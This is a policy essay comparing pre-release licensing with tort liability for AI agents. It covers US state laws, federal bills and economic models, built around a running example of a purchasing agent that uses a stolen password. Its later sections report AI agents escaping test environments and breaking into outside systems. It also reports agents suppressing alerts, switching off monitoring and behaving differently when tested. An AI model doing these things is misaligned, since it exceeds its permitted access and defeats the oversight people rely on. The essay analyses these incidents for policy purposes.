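Weil makes a related objection to using the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model for AI. The Act requires nuclear plants to carry insurance but caps their liability, so the public bears the risk of damage above the cap. Weil argues that this might be acceptable for nuclear plants, which regulators know how to make safe, but not for advanced AI, which nobody yet knows how to make safe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests a different kind of fund, which would receive part of any punitive damages and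 spend it on AI safety.

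## Registration, approval and licensing before release

Regulation before release ranges from a duty to tell the government about a product to a licence that the government can revoke. American law currently falls about midway in that range, and only for companies that build the most powerful models. No state or federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose AI agent. A bill introduced in the US Senate in December 2026 would come closer by requiring approval for the most advanced models that agents run on.

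### Seven levels of control

These controls increase in strictness, and each stops something that the one before it does not. Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and agents built on it will sometimes log in with stolen passwords, as the toner agent did with the dentist's password.

1. Notice: the developer must tell an authority about the model, so officials no longer learn of it from the news.
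2. Registration: the developer must also put its name and a contact on an official register and keep the entry up to date. When someone complains about a stolen password, officials know whom to call.
3. Published safety plan: the developer must explain publicly how it tests its models and what it does about the dangers it finds. It can no longer release a model with no plan at all, and the state can punish it for breaking the plan before anyone gets hurt.
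4. Outside audit: an independent auditor checks whether the developer follows its plan. This exposes a plan that exists only on paper.
5. Power to block: an authority can order the developer to hold back or withdraw the model. An auditor can only report the password problem, but the authority can make the developer stop.
6. Approval before release: the developer has to wait for a yes. A power to block achieves nothing if officials overlook the problem, whereas here the model stays off the market until they have looked at it.
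7. Revocable licence: the developer keeps its approval only while it meets set conditions. If the password problem appears a year after release, officials can withdraw the licence without having to prove an emergency.

On the first five rungs, release is still permitted by default, since a developer that completes the required paperwork may release the model unless someone objects. Under approval and licensing, the developer may not release the model until officials approve it. Registration can have the same effect if officials may refuse to register a model, as in China's filing system.

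### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is on the third rung. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Nobody has to approve the plan, so a weak one can be lawful. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), how California carries out the law will affect AI governance around the world.

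New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The state has already opened a register for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 reaches the fourth rung because it requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

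The penalties are small. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the caps in the three state laws at between $1 million and $3 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue.

A published plan can still matter in court, because the state can compare what the company promised with what it did. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attacks by the company's AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state alleges both inadequate safeguards and misleading public statements about safety.

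None of these laws does much about the toner agent. A small software company that builds it on someone else's model falls below the thresholds, and a dentist's bill is far smaller than the catastrophic harms the laws address.

### Federal control without a statute

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit their most capable ("frontier") models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Later that month, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power when it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which effectively suspended access to it worldwide.

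Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the order came after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. It took no similar action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers about as capable. Anthropic suggested that the order was a misunderstanding. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company still accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process.

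Fable 5 had only weak permission, which did not protect its customers from losing access to the model. The federal government can therefore already reach the fifth rung, but the process is improvised and developers have little idea what would trigger an order.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is less strict. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also includes protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

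The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). If they keep to this, they will have outside audits a year before Illinois requires them. But a company can leave the agreement when an audit becomes inconvenient, and at worst it might then face a claim that it had deceived the public.

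### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill's duties depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Government-licensed private verification organisations would assess the largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by emergency order, even one a company used only internally. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that this version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on the same subjects.

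Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

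| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rung | Power to block | Approval before release | Power to block, with government tests first |
| Who evaluates models | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main difference from the others | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing system for advanced models | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for models' unintended acts against outsiders |
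| Status in early December 2026 | July version in a House committee; revision put forward | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The difference between FRONTIER and MONITOR would matter most if the new regulator were short of staff, because a model that nobody had time to examine would reach the public under FRONTIER but have to wait under MONITOR. Sexton criticised the July version of FRONTIER because it never required anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released.

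Requiring approval before release would still not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped from a test. The SAFE draft addresses this by having government evaluators test models before a company uses them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues think the draft is the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable, under which the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

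A power to block also depends on the developer being able to stop its model. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

Congress is unlikely to pass any of these bills this year. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who sponsor most of the stricter proposals, will then control both chambers. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is unclear what shape an AI law would take, and the president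 could veto one. Prior testing also has some Republican support. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley co-sponsored a bill that would make developers submit powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### What needs the licence

A licensing law has to specify whether the model, the developer, the deployer or the individual agent needs the licence. MONITOR would license the model. This is efficient because one review covers every agent built on it, but the reviewers cannot foresee all those agents. For example, they might find that the model is good at breaking into networks, but they could not know that a software company will later connect it to a purchasing system and let it search the web for trade discounts.

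Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the developer. Her framework would create federal charters like those of banks, separate AI from the big technology platforms and put union and public-interest members on company boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter can cover a company's conduct between releases, including how securely it runs its tests. But withdrawing a charter could shut down all of a company's products at once, so a regulator may hesitate to do it.

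Licensing the deployer makes sense when the danger comes from how an agent is used, as when a company sells hospitals an agent that orders drugs. But deployers often lack the necessary information. Reed and colleagues explain that companies in the supply chain tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They propose dividing responsibility according to what each company contributes, knows and controls. A deployer's licence would therefore work better if developers had to disclose their models' known failures.

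### Registering each agent

A register of agents comes closest to the dentist's problem, because it is the individual agent that holds the passwords and spends the money. Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and that someone gave it access. They cannot establish who is legally responsible for it. They propose a system with three main parts:

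- An independent register links every agent to at least one legal person.
- Each agent carries machine-readable legal terms, and software checks its actions against them as it works.
- Revoking the registration ends the agent's authority to act.

If the toner agent's terms had allowed it to log in only with the firm's own password, the check would have stopped it before it opened the dentist's account.

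The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed a tiered scheme that adds bonds and dispute resolution. A bond is money set aside in advance to cover possible harm. Tiers let the requirements rise with the risk, so an agent that only compares prices could face fewer requirements than one that spends money. If the toner agent had a bond, the dentist could take the $470 bill to the scheme's dispute process and collect from the bond, which would help fill the gap that negligence law leaves.

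Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act relies more on records. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of the bill, a consumer's agent would need limited, documented permission that the user could revoke, and would have to keep a record of its actions. Federal experts would also identify technical standards for how agents prove their identity to websites. The records would help the dentist prove what happened, but only after the dentist had found out whose agent it was.

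All these schemes would have to handle large numbers of short-lived agents. A firm can start a hundred agents in an afternoon and delete them by evening, so registering each one is practical only if software does it automatically. Dishonest users will not register their agents, so someone must turn unregistered agents away, and Blycha and colleagues want organisations to do this. That would not have been enough to protect the dentist, because the shop took the toner agent for a human customer. A shop that admits only registered agents must first be able to tell agents from people, which Amazon has found difficult.

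### The case for licensing, premise by premise

The argument for requiring approval before release has four premises:

- Some harms from AI are so large or lasting that nobody can undo them or pay for them.
- Tests before release can detect the models that would cause them.
- A regulator can judge the tests.
- The delay costs less than the harm it averts.

#### Harms beyond repair

Such harms have not happened yet. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, concedes that the catastrophic effects are still theoretical, though models' ability to carry out cyberattacks is not. The lack of a precedent is a weak objection to the first premise, because by definition the first such harm would come too late to correct. But the premise supports requiring a licence only for models or uses that could cause harm on that scale, not for agents whose mistakes would be minor, such as buying the wrong toner.

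#### Weak tests

Rare behaviour is hard to find by testing. Suppose the toner agent steals a password once in every 10,000 purchases. A test of 1,000 purchases would miss this about 90% of the time, but a million real purchases would produce about 100 thefts. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones.

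Defenders of licensing can reply that a regulator should test what a model can do. A regulator can more easily establish whether a model can break into a protected network than whether it ever will, although a model might hide its ability. Sexton would also release models in stages, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, and keep evaluating them after release. These are good replies, but they make the power to withdraw a licence more important than the decision to grant it, as it was with Cruise's taxis.

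#### Overstretched or captured regulators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton considers this too little to assess models systematically and asks for at least $100 million a year. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) similarly warns that a testing requirement has real force only if the agency can keep pace with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

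FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* favours private verifiers because they have more expertise and capacity, and because standards written into law would soon be out of date. But Sexton warns that verifiers could become rubber stamps, since the developers they examine pay them. A government could reduce this danger by assigning verifiers to developers itself. However, officials who can refuse licences can do so for political reasons, as the order against Fable 5 shows.

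Incumbents might also shape a licensing law to suit themselves. The traditional worry is that large companies welcome costly rules that keep out small rivals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models. The bills partly address this worry by applying only to the largest developers or the most advanced models.

A more recent case suggests the opposite. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's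 control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The danger in this case is that a large developer obtains a weak law, which is no argument against a strong one.

#### The cost of delay

New models appear every few months, while the US Food and Drug Administration can take years to reach a decision. A rough calculation shows how the cost of waiting depends on the quality of the tests. The expected harm averted is

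*p* × *q* × *H*,

where *p* is the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe, *q* is the chance that the tests catch such a model, and *H* is the cost of the catastrophe. Weil's example of a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe gives $2 billion before any testing. If the tests catch half of such models, approval averts $1 billion of expected harm per model. It is then worth having if the delay, the fees and any useful models wrongly refused cost less than that. If the tests catch only one in twenty, the figure falls to $100 million, and a month without a leading model could easily cost society more.

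Nobody knows *p* or *q*, so this does not settle whether approval should be required, but it does show that better tests would strengthen the argument for it more than stricter officials would. A short deadline, such as the 30 days in the June executive order, would limit the delay. Making approval automatic after the deadline would limit it further, but would also turn the requirement back into a power to block releases.

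#### Models from elsewhere

The argument also assumes that a licence would cover the models that matter. Once a developer has published a model's weights, officials cannot recall the copies, and revoking the licence would not stop them from running. For such models, approval before release may be the only measure that works in time. It fails if the developer is abroad and people in the country can still download the model.

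A government can still forbid companies to sell or host an unlicensed foreign model, and most would obey. It can do little about a person who runs one at home, as Chinese users ran OpenClaw. A licence may therefore delay the arrival of a dangerous ability but not prevent it. Even a few months could help defenders repair the weaknesses the model would exploit. The case for an American licence therefore depends on how far ahead American developers are and on whether other countries adopt similar rules.

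#### Free speech

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens, and courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the program's source code was speech and that the rules gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide.

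A licence for AI agents could survive this objection if it regulated what they do. Logging in as a dentist is conduct, and nobody needs a constitutional right to have software do it. A licence that depended on the opinions expressed in a model's output, as parts of China's filing tests do, would almost certainly fail. The licensing procedure matters too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censorship required a quick decision, prompt review by a court and a censor who carried the burden of proof. A court that applied this to AI would make the government prove the danger rather than make the developer prove safety, as supporters of precaution want.

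The objection is strongest for published weights, because releasing a file for others to study and use resembles what Bernstein wanted to do. The government could reply that weights are billions of numbers that people run but hardly ever read. If courts rejected that reply, Congress might not be able to require a license for publishing weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. It could still license agents that companies host on their own servers, but officials can shut those down after release anyway.

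## Licence or liability: the two compared on the same risks

Licensing and liability fail for different reasons. Licensing officials may know too little about an agent, while a developer that knows its agent well may ignore a danger because nobody will make it pay for the harm. Since the 1980s economists have studied which tool suits which kind of risk. Their work favours liability for mistaken purchases, simple rules backed by liability for small harms to strangers, and advance regulation for catastrophes. It gives less support to a licence that applies only at release, which would not have covered the agents in the best-known accidents of 2026 because they were still in testing.

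### Shavell's four tests

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), identified four questions that matter when a society chooses between the two:

- Who knows more about the risk? Liability lets firms choose their own precautions, which is an advantage if they understand the danger better than officials do.
- Can the injurer pay? A firm that owns $1 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $2 million or $200 million.
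- Will anyone sue? Victims may not know who hurt them, or may have lost too little to hire a lawyer.
- What does the system cost to run? Courts cost money only after an accident, while inspectors cost money even if no accident would ever have happened.

Liability works less well when injurers cannot pay damages or victims do not sue, and licensing has neither problem. Liability usually costs less to run, and knowledge of the risk can favour either tool. Liability suits a risk such as felling a garden tree that may hit the neighbour's garage, because no official could know much about that tree, the neighbour can see who did it, and most people can pay for a garage. It is less suited to a company that exposes thousands of people to asbestos, because the illnesses appear much later, victims struggle to prove what caused them, and the harm may exceed everything the company owns. Both examples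 come from Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), which also puts the comparison into mathematical form.

### What society wants and what the firm wants

In Shavell's notation, which differs from that of the earlier formula for approval, *x* is what a firm spends on care. The chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as the firm spends more, and *h* is the harm an accident would do. Society wants the firm to choose the *x* that makes this total as small as possible:

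*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Another dollar of care is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected harm by more than a dollar. But a firm that considers only its own money minimises a different total:

*x* + *q* × *p*(*x*) × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue after an accident, and *y* is the value of the firm's assets. The formula uses min(*h*, *y*), the smaller of the two amounts, because a court cannot collect more than the firm owns. Shavell assumes that the firm always loses if victims sue, as it would under strict liability.

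If a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full, the firm bears the full cost of the harm it causes, and liability alone leads it to take the ideal amount of care. If victims sue only half the time, the firm behaves as if the accident would do half as much harm.

Each firm in the model knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how that potential harm varies across firms, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits the average firm, so it makes safer firms spend too much on precautions and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

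Shavell finds that liability alone is best when the threat of paying damages is complete, and that regulation alone is best when that threat is very weak. In between, society should use both, with a lower regulatory standard than it would set without liability, because the more dangerous firms will exceed the standard anyway to avoid paying damages.

In Shavell's example, an accident costs between $10,000 and $100,000, and without liability the regulator should require $86.12 of care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best requirement falls to $70, and it affects only the few firms that could do the least harm. If firms have $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time, the best requirement is $86.12 again, and no firm takes more care than required.

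### An illustration with agents

Suppose each agent developer can spend nothing, $1 million or $3 million on safety. Half could cause $50 million of harm and half $300 million, depending on which of their customers' systems the agents can reach. Each developer knows which half it is in, but the regulator does not. Victims sue 30% of the time. The first table gives the total cost to society, in millions of dollars, for each level of care.

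| Spending on care | Chance of harm | Total cost if the harm is 50 | Total cost if the harm is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 30 = 30 |
| 1 | 4% | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| 3 | 1% | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

Ideally, low-risk developers would spend $1 million and high-risk ones $3 million, for an average cost of $4.5 million. The second table compares three rules with this ideal, in millions of dollars.

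| Rule | Low-risk developers spend | High-risk developers spend | Average cost to society | Average cost if high-risk developers own only 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 0 | 3 | 5.5 | 9 |
| A duty to spend 3, without liability | 3 | 3 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| A duty to spend at least 1, plus liability | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 8 |

Under liability alone, a low-risk developer that spends nothing on care expects to pay $1.5 million in damages (30% of 10% of $50 million). If it spends $1 million on care, it still expects to pay $0.6 million in damages, for a total of $1.6 million. It therefore spends nothing, which saves it $100,000 but costs society $2 million. High-risk developers stand to pay so much in damages that they spend the full $3 million on care.

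A uniform duty to spend $3 million corrects this mistake but makes low-risk developers overspend. Combining a $1 million duty with liability does best because the duty makes low-risk developers spend $1 million, and the fear of lawsuits makes high-risk developers spend more.

This changes if high-risk developers own only $60 million and low-risk developers can still pay. A high-risk developer then expects to pay $1.72 million in total if it spends $1 million, compared with $3.18 million if it spends $3 million. So it does only what the duty requires, and the average cost to society rises to $8 million. The uniform duty still costs $4.75 million, because it works whether or not anyone sues or can pay.

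The numbers are invented, and small changes can reverse the ranking. If victims sued slightly more than a third of the time, low-risk developers would spend the $1 million even without a duty to do so. High-risk developers would need about $222 million in assets for the fear of lawsuits to make them spend $3 million. Courts could multiply damages to make up for the lawsuits that victims don't bring, but making up for them fully would mean ordering a high-risk developer to pay $1 billion, which it may not have.

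The regulator could also learn to tell the two groups apart, then require $1 million from one and $3 million from the other, which would reach the ideal without lawsuits. The European Union and China are attempting something like this when they sort AI systems by risk. But sorting and checking cost money. When developers are solvent, the combined rule saves $1 million per developer compared with liability alone, so it isn't worth having if it costs more than that to run.

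### Substitutes or complements

Economists once mostly treated regulation and liability as substitutes and advised governments to choose the cheaper one. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, find that the two are complements when firms are very unsure how much care a court will demand. Their argument applies to negligence, and it holds even if every victim sues and every firm can pay.

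Under negligence, a firm that meets the court's standard of care pays nothing, while one that falls just short pays for all the harm. If the standard is fairly clear, firms spend a little extra to be sure of meeting it, so they are already too careful and regulation would make them waste more. If the standard is very unclear, another precaution hardly changes a firm's chance of winning in court, and a careless firm may escape liability. Firms then tend to take too little care, and a legal minimum helps.

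Kolstad and colleagues, like Shavell, conclude that the legal minimum should be below the ideal level of care when liability also applies. In their model, the minimum affects even firms that already exceed it. No court will demand less than the minimum, so raising it leads firms to expect courts to demand more.

They give genetic engineering, when it was new, as an example of a technology whose standard of care was uncertain. The standard for agents is similarly uncertain today. Axios notes that norms for reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. So there is a good case for a legal minimum now, but that case will weaken if courts and industry settle on clear standards.

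These models assume that every firm stays in business, so they leave out a drawback of using both tools. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, examine what happens when courts make mistakes and firms can decide not to offer a product. A company with a safe design may stay out of the market because a court might wrongly find it negligent. This matters most when society gains more from the product than its maker does, which Ramakrishnan believes is true of AI models.

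Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose that a regulator judge the design first, and that courts reduce or waive damages for firms whose designs it finds safe. Such firms should pay nothing if regulators never approve an unsafe design, or if even the unsafe designs do more good than harm. Otherwise, they should pay reduced damages. The pair suggest that a full exemption might make sense for vaccines but not for aeroplanes.

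Agents are more like aeroplanes in this respect, because tests can easily miss rare behaviour and a regulator would approve some dangerous agents. A developer with official approval might deserve lower damages, but hardly an exemption from liability. The argument also leaves out the possibility that a firm cannot pay, so it has little bearing on disasters that would bankrupt the developer.

### A mistaken purchase

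When the toner agent orders 500 cartridges instead of five, all four tests favour liability. The office manager knows how many cartridges the firm needs and the shop knows which orders are unusual, while an official knows neither. Losing the $45,000 at stake would be serious for a small firm but would not bankrupt most shops or developers. The buyer and the seller know each other's names and have a contract to argue about. Settling a few disputes also costs much less than having officials approve every agent that can shop.

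Liability is weakest against developers, who could prevent such errors most cheaply but often exclude their own liability in their contract terms. Requiring a licence would be an expensive way to fix this. A legislature could instead limit what the terms may exclude, much as the European Union already does for defective products that injure people.

Some regulation in advance is still useful here if it is cheap. European payment law, for example, requires many customers to confirm the amount and payee before money leaves their account. The rule costs little, and officials don't need to know anything about toner or the agent for it to work.

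### Small harms to many strangers

Liability works badly for the dentist who received a $470 bill, the customers whose details leaked and the person who lost a place in an Australian fitness class. The developers of popular agents can pay for such losses, but few victims will sue. Many will never find out whose agent was responsible, and a lawyer would cost more than most of them lost. Even those who sue may lose, because American negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss.

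Suppose an agent makes ten million purchases a year and uses a stranger's password in one out of every 10,000. A thousand people lose $470 each, or $470,000 in total. If 2% of them sue and win, the developer pays $9,400. It has no financial reason to spend $50,000 to prevent the thefts, although society would be $420,000 better off if it did.

One solution is to make lawsuits more likely. Lawyers can combine many small claims into one case. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, suggested to Axios that such firms can act almost as "private attorneys general". Actual attorneys general can sue without finding a victim willing to go to court. Records of what each agent did would help both law firms and attorneys general.

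The other solution is a legal minimum. The law could require an agent to use only the passwords its user is entitled to give it, and require its developer to record every login. It hardly matters for rules like these that officials usually know less than developers. Shavell observes that some of the knowledge behind regulation is almost common knowledge, such as the danger of driving fast near a school. Officials can likewise see that a purchasing agent should not log in as a dentist, even if they don't understand language models.

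Neither rule requires a licence, because a regulator can fine a developer that breaks one without examining every agent before sale, just as the police fine drivers who speed. An examination would add cost and delay, and a test of 1,000 purchases would miss this fault about 90% of the time. The minimum should also leave liability in place, because developers will discover dangers that no rule covers.

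### A rare catastrophe

The test of ability to pay matters most when the harm could be enormous. In Weil's example of a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $2 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so even if it is certain to be sued, its expected loss is only $200 million. It will therefore refuse to spend $500 million on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though this would prevent $2 billion in expected harm.

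Running costs matter little here, though they usually favour liability over licensing. There are only about five leading developers, so Sexton's proposed $100 million a year for the federal testing centre would come to about $20 million per developer.

Knowledge is the difficult test because each side knows only part of the risk. Developers know more than officials about how they trained a model, but a government may know more about the weaknesses of its power grid or the plans of hostile states. Shavell extends his analysis to cases like this. The case for regulation grows stronger when the danger is much greater than firms believe. If firms overestimate the danger enough, liability alone is better because it already makes them sufficiently careful.

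But perhaps neither developers nor regulators know how likely a catastrophe is or which precautions would prevent it. Shavell's tests show that liability gives developers too little reason to avoid the largest disasters, but not that a regulator could do better. That depends on the quality of safety requirements and of the methods for testing models, which are both still weak. Regulation of the most capable models is therefore justified mainly because liability alone is known to be inadequate. Liability should still apply alongside regulation, because the fear of losing $100 billion gives developers a strong, though insufficient, incentive to take precautions.

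Existing laws fit this reasoning imperfectly. Schwartzstein and Shleifer note that inability to pay is mostly a problem of small firms, while governments often regulate large ones. The main duties in California's and New York's AI laws likewise fall on large developers. This makes some sense, because large developers have usually built the most powerful models. But a poor company with an equally powerful model would escape those duties, even though it would have less to lose from a disaster.

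### The break-ins of 2026

The accidents of summer 2026 show how licensing and liability work in practice. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

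The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the state's case against OpenAI. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. But OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

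Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed four between July and September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered outside companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

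These accidents contradict an assumption of Shavell's basic model, that firms know the risks they create. If the state's account is right, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing until the victim called. A developer cannot weigh a risk it has not noticed, so the threat of damages would have helped only by making it watch its tests more closely. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

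#### What regulators did

Hugging Face knew who had attacked it and could have afforded a lawyer, but it chose not to sue. If even a victim in that position doesn't sue, many accidents will not lead to private lawsuits. OpenAI did, however, face a separate lawsuit.

Public authorities were more active. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Gold, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded information from the company. California opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The Federal Trade Commission confirmed the same month that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI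 over safety incidents*, 2026).

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's own AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents. One of the office's directors said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The office also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents.

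None of these authorities needed a new law on agents, which supports the view that existing law can apply to a technology it doesn't mention. But they had to use laws written for other purposes. Consumer protection law, for example, covers a company that promises the public it will test safely and then tests carelessly. A company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of deception, so relying on this law could lead developers to promise less. Laws that require developers to publish a safety plan reduce this problem.

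California also argues in its suit of 16 November that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance (roughly, an unreasonable interference with the community's rights). It wants civil penalties, OpenAI's profits from the alleged practices and a court order to change those practices. OpenAI replied in a statement to Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

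This suit has features of both liability and regulation. It follows harm, as a liability claim does, but the order California wants would set rules for OpenAI's future tests, as regulation does. The suit also doesn't depend on victims choosing to sue. However, an order would bind only OpenAI, although its rivals had similar accidents, and a judge would have to write safety rules without a regulator's technical staff. The suit came almost four months after the announcement of the attack, and a trial will take much longer, whereas California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash in San Francisco.

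### What a licence for release would have changed

Approval before release would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not put the experimental model on sale. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* nevertheless describes the model as "released".

Requiring approval might even make escapes more likely, because developers would have to run more tests of the worst their models can do. According to California's complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards during experiments. Government testers can also have accidents. In July, during a test by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The institute reports that no harm resulted.

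A release licence could still have had an indirect effect. If officials could refuse a licence to a developer that had tested carelessly, the developer would risk a delayed launch whether or not any victim sued, and that risk could be a stronger deterrent than damages. But officials would first have to learn about the carelessness, and OpenAI's managers apparently learned about the attack from its victim.

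Rules for the tests themselves would have been more useful. They could require a developer to do four things before it tests a model that can break into computers:

- cut the test off from the internet, and have someone outside the team check that this has worked
- watch the agents continuously, with a person on duty who can stop them
- keep the monitoring system where the agents cannot change it
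- report any escape to the authorities and the victims within a few days.

An outside check might well have caught Anthropic's configuration error. It would probably have missed the unknown flaw in OpenAI's case, but someone watching the agents could have acted on the earlier warnings. The third rule is necessary because OpenAI discovered that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the complaint as reported by Associated Press.

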